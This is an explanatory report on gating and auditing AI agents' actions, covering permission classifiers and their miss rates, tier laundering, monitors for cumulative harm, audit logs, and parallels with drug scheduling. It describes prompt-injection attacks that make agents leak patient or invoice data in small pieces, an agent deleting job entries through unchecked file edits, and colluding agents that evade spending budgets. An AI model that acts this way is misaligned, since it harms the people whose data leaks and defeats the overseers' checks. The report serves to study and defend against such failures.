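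Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those who follow this advice use manual approval where mistakes do the most damage, so manual sessions could produce more serious harm even if people reviewed just as well as the classifier. The tester study avoids this problem because the person and the classifier judged the same commands.

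### A test with ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on cases harder than the testers' clearly dangerous commands. In these cases, the user's aim is clear, but the instruction doesn't make clear exactly what the agent may touch. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but other people have jobs with very similar names. A fixed rule determines which jobs the request covers.

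The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected at least one thing the user had not authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files in that folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes opened the list and deleted the entry instead. The agent was not trying to evade the classifier, but these edits still bypassed it, and all 51 unauthorised ones went through.

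The file edits account for only a small part of the miss rate. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (31.9%). It was more likely to stop an action with many targets than one with a single wrong target, partly because the mix of tasks differed. On live systems, it caught more of the unauthorised actions, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

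Auto mode therefore made little difference overall. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks. The exception was restarting services, where the rate rose from 43.8% without checks to 59.4% with auto mode.

A model judged whether each action was authorised. A person who checked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44, and changing the six disputed ones would barely affect the miss rate. But the test used one agent and four invented workplaces, and ran each request only once. Ji and colleagues warn against treating the result as the rate to expect in everyday use.

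### Why the miss rates differ

| Test | Dangerous actions in the test | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that somebody noticed | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 91 unauthorised actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | The same 91 plus 51 file edits | 81.0% |
| Anthropic, August | One clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers | 11% |

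These figures are consistent because they describe different mixtures of easy and hard cases. A command that wipes a whole disk is an easy case because it looks dangerous whoever runs it. Commands to cancel job 4812 and job 4819 are harder to judge, because they look alike and only the list of job owners shows that one of them is wrong. The agent has read that list, but the software removes tool results before the classifier decides, which keeps the agent from persuading the classifier but also removes the information the classifier would need in these cases.

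Anyone using a published miss rate therefore has to consider how obvious their own agent's mistakes would be. If nine in ten of the clinic's dangerous calls were as obvious as the testers' commands and the rest were as ambiguous as Ji and colleagues' tasks, the classifier would miss about 17% of them. The clinic's most worrying jobs, such as finding duplicate patient records, are closer to the ambiguous tasks.

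### What has changed since April

Auto mode began as an optional preview for some business customers. By late November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the usual classifier. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's documentation, describes several changes that bear on the earlier misses:

- An approval now has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch a force-push will overwrite. It normally covers one action. This addresses the mistaken readings of consent behind most of the March misses.
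- The classifier blocks commands on shared computers that reach beyond the job the user named, and deletions of stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name.
- Before a command that would discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the answer.

The last change supplies some of the missing context without the agent's own account of it. Such context seems to help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, built artificial attacks on the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%, mainly after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting.

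Edits in the working folder still skip the classifier, except in certain protected locations, so an agent could still cancel somebody's job by editing an unprotected list. The 81% figure describes the product as it was in April. The new rules may have reduced it for commands, but probably not for edits.

### Putting the catch rates into the approval formula

The invented figures for the three actions that needed approval under the clinic's formula were based on a reviewer catching 60% to 80% of errors. The table uses measured rates instead. On ambiguous tasks, the classifier caught 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it evaluated.

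| Action | Average loss without review | Cost of a person's review | Saved by a person at 13.6% | Saved by a person at 5% | Saved by the classifier at 89% | Saved by the classifier at 29.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a patient's record | £10 | £3 | £1.36 | £0.50 | £8.90 | £2.97 |
| Pay £1,500 to a new account | £21 | £2 | £2.86 | £1.05 | £18.69 | £6.24 |
| Email a test result | £20 | £1 | £2.72 | £1.00 | £17.80 | £5.94 |

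At the testers' average rate, the manager's review of deletions costs more than it saves. At the rate after 50 requests, the review of emails breaks even and the other two reviews cost more than they save. The classifier is worthwhile in every row if a check costs a few pence. If each false alarm wastes £1 of somebody's time, false alarms add less than a penny to the cost of each call at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and about 32p at 31.9%.

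All of these catch rates come from coding, and a manager might read a payment request more attentively than a programmer reads a command. The table also assumes the full cost of a careful review, though an approval may take only a two-second click. At 2p a click, asking about every action would be worth the cost under the formula, even with a 5% catch rate.

That recommendation would be wrong, because the formula uses a fixed catch rate, when each extra request may lower the rate for all the others. Suppose the agent makes 200 calls a day that the clinic could review. Ten of them carry an average loss of £20 each, and the other 190 carry 10p each. A manager who reviews all 200 and catches 5% of errors saves about £11 a day, while one who reviews only the ten risky calls and catches 17% saves £34. This assumes that the number of requests caused the decline among the testers. Bayview's experience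 shows that the gain could be much smaller if the requests are poor.

### Fewer approvals, better prepared

A classifier reduces the value of human approval, because a person only needs to catch what it misses. Deleting a patient's record causes an average loss of £10. If the classifier stops 89% of the bad deletions, £1.10 of that loss remains. A careful manager who catches 70% of the remaining bad deletions saves 77p, less than the £3 cost of the review. If the agent is choosing between two similar records and the classifier stops only 29.7%, £7.03 remains and the same manager saves £4.92, which justifies the review. So the clinic should ask a person when the right target is in doubt, even if the classifier alone is enough for an obviously destructive command.

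This also matches what each reviewer knows. A model can recognise a dangerous command at any hour, on the first call or the five-hundredth. It is much worse at judging which record the user meant, but the user or the manager can often settle that in seconds. Asking them "may the agent run this command?" wastes that knowledge. The clinic's gateway already shows the manager both records, and it should also display when the backup expires and the question "Do these records belong to the same person?"

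The clinic could also have the agent present one plan listing 12 pairs of records, instead of interrupting the manager 12 times in an afternoon. The gateway could then apply the approval only to that exact list. Users are willing to reject plans, which suggests that the manager would pay more attention to one plan than to 12 separate requests, although a list of 200 pairs would probably get as little attention as 200 requests.

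Some actions should be blocked even when the classifier and the user would otherwise allow them. In auto mode, the classifier never approves a category of actions that includes sending secrets outside the organisation. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Like the hard stops at the hospital with tiered alerts in Paterno and colleagues' study, this block doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

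Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But its own testers let through 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so human review could easily fail. It is more likely to work at the clinic if the manager gets three requests a day and has time to open the records before answering.

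## How can the tiers be audited, and harm from many small actions caught?

Even a careful practice manager who judges requests one at a time can miss harm that builds up across them. Twenty short emails can together reveal a patient's medical history, even if no one would object to any single email. The clinic needs records that link an agent's actions to each other, both to catch this and to check afterwards whether its gates worked. Doctors and pharmacists have a similar problem with controlled drugs, because a patient can collect a dangerous amount through prescriptions that are each proper.

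### How medicine tracks controlled drugs

American records follow a controlled drug from the factory to the patient.

| Record | How it works | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Supply reports | Manufacturers and distributors report their transactions in Schedule II drugs, and some others, to the DEA | A pharmacy that buys far more than similar pharmacies |
| Inventories | Pharmacies and hospitals count their stock at least every two years, with an exact count for Schedule II | Drugs that have gone missing |
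| Hospital diversion checks | Hospitals compare the doses staff took from a drug cabinet with the doses they recorded giving, returning or discarding | A nurse who takes out more than patients receive |
| Prescription monitoring databases | Pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense to a state database | A patient who gets the same drug from several prescribers |

Medicare also has a system for finding patients who may be at risk of a substance use disorder, according to StatPearls (2025).

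An inventory can expose a loss that doesn't appear in a pharmacy's records, because somebody counts the tablets on the shelf. If the pharmacy started with 1,000 oxycodone tablets and dispensed 900, it should have 100 left. If it has 60, then 40 are missing.

Prescription monitoring databases help catch excess that builds up across several prescriptions. Suppose a patient sees four doctors in two months, and each prescribes a month's supply of oxycodone for back pain. Each prescription looks proper to the doctor who writes it, but the database lists all four together, so the next doctor or pharmacist who checks can see that the patient has collected four months' supply in two months.

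One organisation's records can miss a lot. Hoppe, Tolle and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Statewide Opioid Prescribing Limits and Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Mandates*, studied 35,461 patients whose Colorado health system records showed no opioid prescription in the past year. The state database showed that about 30% of them had received opioids elsewhere.

A database also needs a rule for raising an alert. In the Australian state of Victoria, the software displays a red alert if a patient has had monitored drugs from four or more prescribers in 90 days. Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation on Rates and Characteristics*, found that 2.3% of about 810,000 patients met this criterion at some point, but in 96% of the episodes all the prescribers were at one clinic. Many of these patients had probably seen whichever doctor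 was free. A simple count therefore flags a lot of ordinary care, although the data covered only about 55% of local practices and so missed some patients who moved between clinics.

The count does identify people at higher risk. In Quebec, patients who went from doctor to doctor for opioids were about five times as likely to overdose, according to *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids*, though the estimate is imprecise. Most overdoses involved patients who had not gone from doctor to doctor.

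### Do mandatory checks work?

*Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities* explains that few American prescribers checked the databases when doing so was voluntary. Many states therefore made it compulsory, but the results are disappointing.

Since 2018, Colorado has required prescribers to check a prescription database before a patient's second opioid prescription. Using click logs, Hoppe and colleagues found that prescribers opened the database for 1,234 of 9,423 second prescriptions (13.1%), even though it was available inside the patient's record without a separate login. The same law limits a first prescription to seven days, and prescribers followed that limit 78.5% of the time. Some patients may have qualified for exemptions that the researchers couldn't identify, but these are unlikely to explain a gap this large. A day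 limit is also easier to follow than an instruction to look something up and interpret it.

*Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* (Constantin, Waljee and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 states that introduced mandates with 10 that did not, using 597,455 operations on older patients. The mandates had no detectable effect on opioid prescribing overall or on adverse events, which included overdoses, hospital stays and deaths. In the five strictest states, prescriptions for more than seven days fell by 3 percentage points, but this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. If surgeons ignored the mandates as often as Colorado's prescribers did, these results are little evidence of what a check would achieve if prescribers followed it.

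In Victoria, the share of patients with four or more prescribers fell 15.4% below the expected level when voluntary checks began in April 2019. Picco and colleagues found no further immediate drop when checks became compulsory a year later, though the pandemic makes that period hard to interpret.

Sending the information to the right person may work better than ordering everyone to look for it. *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* describes a randomised trial of 754 patients who had used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies in three months. When researchers sent these patients' histories to their prescribers, the number of prescribers the patients used fell by about 24% more than under usual care. The trial did not measure overdoses. Of eight studies covered by *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids* (Peri, Honeycutt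 and colleagues, 2024), half found fewer opioid deaths and half found an increase or no change.

### What happens after an alert

An alert can harm a patient if the doctor responds by cutting off treatment. Peri and colleagues report that some prescribers said they used the databases to "weed out" difficult patients. In *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, Picco, Xia and colleagues ran an experiment with written cases and found that both alerts and signs of economic disadvantage made pharmacists less willing to supply opioids.

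CDC (2022) warns that stopping long-term, high-dose opioids has been associated with mental health crises, overdoses and deaths. The evidence is mixed. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* examined 415,123 periods of stable treatment and found slightly more overdoses and suicides after gradual reductions than with no dosage change, but no significant difference after abrupt stops. Patients who lose a prescription may also turn to other drugs, and *Opioid deprescribing* cites research that links monitoring policies to more heroin overdoses.

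Nielsen, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Prescription opioid supply-restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications*, studied Victoria after it combined compulsory checks with tighter subsidy rules. Among patients prescribed opioids, emergency visits involving opioids had been rising and then declined, but not significantly faster than in a comparison group. Visits involving other substances jumped by about 11 per 100,000 patients relative to that group, then fell below their earlier level within two years.

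A limit can also cause harm if it stops an agent halfway through a job. The clinic's agent might have cancelled a patient's appointment but not yet booked the new one. When an alert goes off, the software should hold the next risky action and show a person the history, but still let the agent finish or reverse a harmless step it has already begun.

### Tier laundering

Tier laundering is a series of low-tier actions that together have a high-tier effect. Bahidika gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then leaks it through 25 small web requests. Each request might be in tier 1 or 2 (act or notify), but the leak as a whole belongs in tier 3 or 4 (approve or forbid).

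Bahidika proposes an algorithm that runs before each action:

1. Look up the action's own tier.
2. Add the action to a window of recent actions, and update the running totals for cost, changes made, outside contacts and sensitive reads.
3. Compare the window with a list of known dangerous patterns, each of which has its own tier.
4. If any total is over its limit, require at least tier 3.
5. Apply the highest tier from these steps.

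Suppose a forged email persuades the clinic's agent to send patients' diagnoses to an outside address, one at a time. The clinic's rules put reads in tier 1 and short emails without attachments in tier 2. Its limits, invented for this example, are four changes, three outside contacts and three sensitive reads in an hour. It has not listed any dangerous patterns.

| | Action | Own tier | Changes | Outside contacts | Sensitive reads | Tier applied |
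|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read tomorrow's appointment times | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Move an appointment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Read patient A's notes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Email the outside address | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Read patient B's notes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Email the same address | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | Read patient C's notes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | Email the same address | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
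| 9 | Read patient D's notes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | **3** |
| 10 | Email the same address | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | **3** |

The fourth sensitive read crosses the limit, so action 9 has to wait for approval. By then the agent has sent three patients' diagnoses. A check for a repeated pattern, such as "read notes, then email the same outside address" three times, would have stopped the third email at action 8. If the clinic holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, staff might still be able to cancel the first two.

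The example also shows some weaknesses in the algorithm. Once a total is over its limit, the algorithm raises every action to at least tier 3, so the agent would need approval even to look up the clinic's opening hours, and the manager would get too many requests. Raising only the actions that add to that total would be better. A receptionist who asks for summaries of five patients' notes would also exceed the limit, much as patients of a busy practice set off Victoria's alert. But an agent that leaks one diagnosis a day would never exceed it, and neither would one that puts everything it has read into a single email.

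Bahidika did not test the algorithm, and calls doing so a priority for the field.

### Tests of cumulative limits

Two studies from later in 2026 tested other ways to catch cumulative harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor that tracks where data came from instead of counting actions. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and try to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the monitor has recorded that the file contains material from the invoice rows and checks this against the user's restriction.

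The researchers removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. The agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught (of 80) | Attacks that succeeded (of 120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 52 |
| Full monitor | 69 (86%) | 6 |
| Without the links between files | 48 (60%) | 18 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 (38%) | 27 |
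| Without the history of earlier steps | 16 (20%) | 31 |

The full monitor slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed, from 104 of 120 to 100. The monitor depended on complete records. When the researchers withheld part of the record, it caught 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking every unclear case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. Attacks designed to get around the monitor lowered its catch rate to 75%. The violations came from scripted variations on 16 scenarios, so a real office could produce kinds of violation that the test did not include.

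Harm can also build up across several agents. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The firm was willing to put at most $250,000 at risk of unrecoverable loss. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. With limits only on individual agents, the firm exceeded its $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, and the amount at risk averaged 2.4 times that limit.

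Mohammadi's alternative is a shared budget. Before each order, the software reserves 52% of the order's value, an amount chosen to cover the unrecoverable loss in 95% of cases. It refuses any order that would take the total reserved above $250,000, so it allows about $480,000 of orders. Splitting a large order into many small ones doesn't get around the limit, because the amount reserved depends on the orders' total value, not their number. The firm never exceeded its limit in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.3%. But the budget let through only 14% of the sudden burst of orders.

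The budget depends on accurate estimates of loss. When the software charged half the correct amount, the firm exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, it did so in 77%. Resetting the budget at fixed intervals also let through 72% of an attack spread over three periods. A rolling window would make such an attack harder.

Simple spending caps are easier to get right because everyone agrees on the unit. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, tested a cap that refused all 30 over-budget runs before they cost anything. Information has no agreed unit, and Surapani and colleagues' review of 89 sources found no mechanism that limited an agent's total use of information to what its task required. Hossain and colleagues' monitor can partly do this, but only if the user has stated a restriction.

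All these methods need a shared history. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) argues that separate checks on each agent miss risks that arise when one agent's action builds on another's. If the clinic's reception agent reads the notes and its billing agent sends the emails, separate counts for each agent would show nothing unusual. The clinic should keep the totals at the gateway that both agents use, with one budget for money and another for the number of patients whose details leave the clinic.

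### What one audit record should contain

Suppose the practice manager approves the deletion of duplicate record 4417. A useful entry in the audit log would look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked | The receptionist, from their own login at 14:02: "tidy up duplicate records" |
| Exact action | Delete patient record 4417, version 12 |
| Tier | 3, under the rule for deleting patients' records |
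| Policy version | Version 38 of the clinic's rules |
| Approver | The practice manager, who received the request at 14:05, opened both records and approved it at 14:07 |
| Result | Allowed at 14:08; the database reported success |
| Evidence from the affected system | The database's own log shows one record moved to the holding folder, with its transaction number |

Recording the policy version lets an auditor rerun the decision under the rules that applied at the time. Otherwise, an action that was allowed in March could look like a violation in June if the rules had changed. The log should also include refusals, since a series of refused deletions may be the first sign of an attack.

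The last field matters most because it doesn't depend on the agent or the gateway. Mohammadi similarly treats settlement receipts as the only reliable evidence of how much money a firm got back. Bahidika would also record the model's stated reasoning, which may help an investigator but, like the "confession" at PocketOS, is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. They also note that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, although it does not prescribe a design.

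### How chained hashes expose later edits

Someone who misuses an agent may also try to alter the log. A hash chain makes this harder by using the same kind of digest, or hash, that ties an approval to one exact action. The software computes a code for each entry by hashing the entry and the previous code together:

code of entry n = hash(entry n + code of entry n − 1)

In a simplified example, the log records refunds of £40, £25 and £60. Each refund's code is the last two digits of (previous code × 7 + amount), with 0 as the previous code for the first refund.

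| Refund | Original code | Code after someone changes £40 to £10 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 |
| Second | 05 | 95 |
| Third | 95 | 25 |

Changing the first refund changes every later code. A real hash is much longer, and its design makes it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same code.

Someone who controls the whole log could still edit an entry and recalculate the codes to match. The clinic should send the latest code to an outside party, such as its auditor, every hour. The auditor can then detect if anyone later changes or deletes an entry logged before the last code was sent.

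The chain does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a faulty gateway records an approval that never happened, the chain preserves the false entry. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues explain that a digital signature proves that somebody used a particular key, but not that a person understood and intended the result.

The chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, because the gateway can't record actions that bypass it. As with missing oxycodone, the remedy is to compare two independent counts. If the database shows 14 deletions in a month and the gateway's log shows 13, someone has to find the unlogged deletion.

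### What an auditor would measure

The auditor can also use the comparison between the database and the gateway to count actions above the agent's tier, which is the first measure. This count includes any deletion of a patient's record without a matching approval, whether or not it did harm.

Finding misclassified actions takes human judgement. Two people could separately grade a random sample of calls without seeing the assigned tier or the outcome. The sample must include plenty of tier 1 calls, because a dangerous action that the rules misclassify as tier 1 would otherwise never reach a reviewer.

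The third measure is whether people read what they approve. If a manager approves a request containing two patient records two seconds after it appears, that is good evidence that the manager didn't read the records. A slow approval is weaker evidence that the manager did read them, since the manager may have been on the phone. In Hossain and colleagues' study, 80 volunteers reviewed requests from agents, and half of the requests were unsafe.

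| What reviewers saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% |
| The full history in time order | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% |
| The same history, linked to a statement of the action's effect | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% |

People who saw the linked history were faster and approved fewer unsafe requests than those who saw it in time order, although the difference in approvals could be due to chance. So the auditor should look for implausibly fast approvals rather than reward slow ones. Click logs like those in Colorado can show whether the manager opened the records. The clinic could also plant an occasional fake request that does nothing if someone approves it.

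Undo drills test whether actions are as reversible as their tiers assume. Each month, staff could restore a few randomly chosen records from the holding folder and a copy of the database from backup. They should time the work and check that restoring old data doesn't erase newer entries. Twenty successful drills in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so a short run of successes is weak evidence that restoring works 99% of the time.

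### How many actions to check

Suppose the clinic's agents make 50,000 calls a year, and 50 of those calls (one in 1,000) break the rules. An auditor who checks 100 calls at random has less than a 10% chance of finding one. A sample needs about 3,000 calls to have a 95% chance of including one, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 0.001). Checking them at a minute each would take 50 hours.

Checking the riskiest calls more heavily takes much less work. Suppose 1,000 of the calls delete records, move money or send information outside, and 40 of the 50 violations are among them. That is a 4% violation rate, so a random sample of 75 of these calls has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Small random samples from all calls, like Utah's weekly checks of prescriptions, are still worth keeping because the other ten violations are among the 49,000 calls that look safe.

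Software can check some rules on every call, such as whether each deletion had an approval. The auditor can then use the sample for questions that require judgement, such as whether the two records belonged to the same person.

### What the records cost in privacy

Records that can expose misuse can also expose private information about people who did nothing wrong. A prescription database, for example, includes patients who took opioids after an operation as well as those who sold them. Picco and colleagues note that only clinicians can look at these databases in Australia, but in the United States the police can too.

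Such data is also put to new uses. According to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, 52 of 54 American monitoring programmes use NarxCare, a commercial product that turns prescription records into a risk score for each patient. Its formula is secret, and *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* reports that few systems of this kind have been validated. *Automated opioid risk scores* objects that outsiders cannot reproduce the scores, even though they may influence whether a patient gets treatment.

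An agent's log could contain patients' notes, staff messages and passwords, which would make it a target for thieves. The clinic can reduce the risk by recording that the agent read record 4417, version 12, without copying the record. If an investigator might need the text of an email, the clinic can store it separately, with tighter access and an expiry date, and put only its hash in the log. The clinic can then erase the text without breaking the chain. A thief could identify a short text, such as a diagnosis, by hashing every common diagnosis and comparing the results, so the software should add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and erase that value along with the text.

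The log also records how staff work, including how many seconds the manager spent on each approval. If the clinic used those times to rank employees, people would soon learn to leave a request open for half a minute before clicking, and the times would no longer show who reads the requests.

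## Who would write the list of action classes, and how would it change?

An auditor can check whether the clinic's agent kept to its tiers, but how sensible those tiers are depends on who wrote them and how often somebody revises them. The United States has dealt with both problems in its drug law since 1970, with mixed results.

### How a drug gets onto the list

Congress put the first drugs in their schedules when it passed the Controlled Substances Act. Roughly 400 are now controlled, according to Mikos, in *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling*, and anyone with an interest can petition the DEA to move one. The ordinary process has four steps:

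1. The DEA asks the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation.
2. HHS gives the work to the FDA, then recommends a schedule.
3. The DEA publishes a proposed rule. The public can comment, and affected parties can ask for a hearing before a judge.
4. The DEA makes the final decision.

Both agencies have to consider eight factors:

- the drug's potential for abuse
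- the scientific evidence on its effects in the body
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- the history and current pattern of abuse
- how widespread, long-lasting and significant the abuse is
- the risk to public health
- how likely it is to cause dependence
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled drug, meaning a chemical one step away from it

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this process in September 2026. *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the audit, reports that the DEA acted on 208 substances between 2020 and 2025. The DEA needed an HHS evaluation for 95 of them and always got one. Its decision matched the HHS recommendation in all 84 cases with a final decision.

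That record is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because the law produces much of the agreement. Under a 2024 Justice Department opinion, the HHS recommendation binds the DEA until formal rulemaking begins and deserves significant deference afterwards. The FDA has also never defined "potential for abuse" in writing. Its officials told GAO that this causes trouble when a drug doesn't resemble anything already scheduled, such as xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. The FDA took three years to send back a recommendation on xylazine.

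### Emergency orders and chemical copies

A new street drug is uncontrolled until someone lists it, and a chemist can change a molecule much faster than two agencies can evaluate the new drug. The law has two remedies for this problem.

One is temporary scheduling, which lets the DEA put a drug in Schedule I for two years if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety, and for a third year if permanent scheduling is pending. The DEA has to consider only the three factors on patterns of abuse, the extent of abuse and public health.

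The other is the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. It covers a substance that is substantially similar in chemical structure to a Schedule I or II drug and that has, or that the seller claims has, a substantially similar or stronger effect. If someone intends it for human consumption, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug even though it is on no list. But prosecutors have to prove the similarity case by case, and expert chemists can disagree about it. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that make it an analogue.

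The ordinary process could not handle fentanyl-related substances because there were too many to evaluate individually. In February 2018 the DEA used a temporary order to put a whole class of them in Schedule I. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) reports that FDA officials told GAO the class could include nearly 24 million chemicals, depending on which variations count. Congress kept extending the order, and in July 2025 it put the class in Schedule I permanently, without any evaluation. Research organisations had warned that under such a broad rule, people could be convicted over substances that turn out to have little or no potential for abuse.

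### Marijuana's move

Moving a drug down the list can be harder than adding one. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, and in 1992, 2001, 2011 and 2016 the DEA refused petitions to move it. President Biden asked for a new review in October 2022, and in August 2023 HHS recommended moving it to Schedule III.

The agencies disagreed about what counts as a "currently accepted medical use". The DEA had long required the kind of rigorous evidence that supports FDA approval. HHS introduced a test that accepted widespread clinical experience with some credible scientific support, and marijuana passed because more than 30,000 practitioners had recommended it in 38 states. The Justice Department sided with HHS in April 2024, and the DEA proposed rescheduling marijuana that May. A judge suspended the hearing on the proposal in January 2025. Gibson Dunn's *DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana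 to Schedule III* (2026) reports that the DEA's only administrative judge retired six months later.

After an executive order from President Trump, the Justice Department moved FDA-approved marijuana products and marijuana under a state medical licence into Schedule III on 28 April 2026. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I. The department relied on a power to carry out treaty obligations, which let it skip the usual public comment. In May, Nebraska, Indiana, and Louisiana asked a federal appeals court to review the change (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

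A new hearing on the rest of the drug began on 29 June, and the DEA has published transcripts of 11 days of it. The only outside participants were opponents of the move. Hasse (2026) reports in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* that the judge paused the case on 29 September to consider whether GAO's findings belonged in it. He later admitted GAO's report but refused to reopen the hearing, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). The parties had filed their last briefs by 6 November, and Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the judge had yet to decide. His decision will be a recommendation, and the DEA will then have to make its own decision.

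In late 2026, the same plant is in Schedule I or Schedule III depending on the seller's licence. Some in the industry dislike even Schedule III, the looser of the two. Jackson (2026), in *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, argues that Schedule III's rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug and that cannabis isn't one.

### Mikos's criticism of the schedules

Mikos thinks the framework forces poor choices because it has several criteria for classifying a drug but lets one of them decide. Suppose a drug has less potential for abuse than those in Schedules I and II, causes only limited dependence, and has no accepted medical use. The first finding fits Schedule III, the second Schedule V, and the last Schedule I. The Act has no rule for resolving this conflict. Since the 1970s the DEA has held that a drug with no accepted medical use must go in Schedule I, however mild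 it is.

It is then hard to move a drug out of Schedule I. The DEA's test requires large clinical trials, which Schedule I's restrictions make hard to run. The HHS test requires widespread medical experience with the drug, which doctors can gain only if voters in many states first legalise it. Mikos doubts that psilocybin, LSD or MDMA will meet either test soon. He proposes no longer treating medical use as decisive when a drug lacks a high potential for abuse.

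Entries on a list of agent actions could get stuck in the same way. If the clinic forbids its agent to merge duplicate records, the clinic never sees how well the agent merges them, so it has no evidence for changing the rule. It can gather that evidence by letting the agent propose merges on a copy of the database and having staff compare the proposals with their own decisions. Utah's pilots similarly began with doctors checking the AI's prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy.

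### What happens to a tool nobody has listed?

Suppose the clinic's software supplier adds a "merge records" tool one morning. If the clinic used the default for street drugs, which allows anything not listed, the agent could merge two patients' histories that afternoon.

No central list could keep up with the number of tools. The DEA acted on about 35 substances a year in the period GAO studied. At that pace, grading the 177,436 tools in Stein's collection would take about 5,000 years. A body grading tools would be faster, because tools are much easier to assess than drugs and many are near-duplicates, but new ones would keep arriving while it worked.

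Medicine also has the opposite default, since a company cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, whether or not the drug is on any schedule. The gateway likewise refuses any call that no rule permits. This default suits agents better because delay usually does less harm than an unreviewed action. New tools still have to wait for grading, and if the supplier adds 30 a month and each takes ten minutes to grade, someone at the clinic spends five hours a month on it.

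Temporary grades would ease this. The manager could put the merge tool in tier 3 for 90 days, so that the agent can use it with approval while the clinic learns what it does. Once the grade expires, the agent's requests to use the tool should be refused, so that forgetting about the grade does no harm beyond some inconvenience. By contrast, fentanyl-related substances would have lost their blanket control if the temporary order had lapsed, which put Congress under pressure to extend it. An update that changes what a tool does should also cancel its grade.

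An analogue rule would help with actions that go by another name, such as destroying a record by blanking its fields. The clinic could say that any call that makes a record unreadable counts as a deletion. Such a rule works well as an instruction to whoever grades the tools, but less well inside the gateway, which must decide in a fraction of a second and without expert testimony on what "substantially similar" means. The clinic still needs a concrete rule there, such as a list of the fields the agent may change.

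### Three possible authors

Model developers could write the list. They see how their models fail across thousands of customers, and they can change a rule for all of them at once, as Anthropic did with auto mode several times in 2026. But developers don't know which of two records the clinic could do without. They also have a reason to grade leniently, because they sell a product that people like less when it interrupts them.

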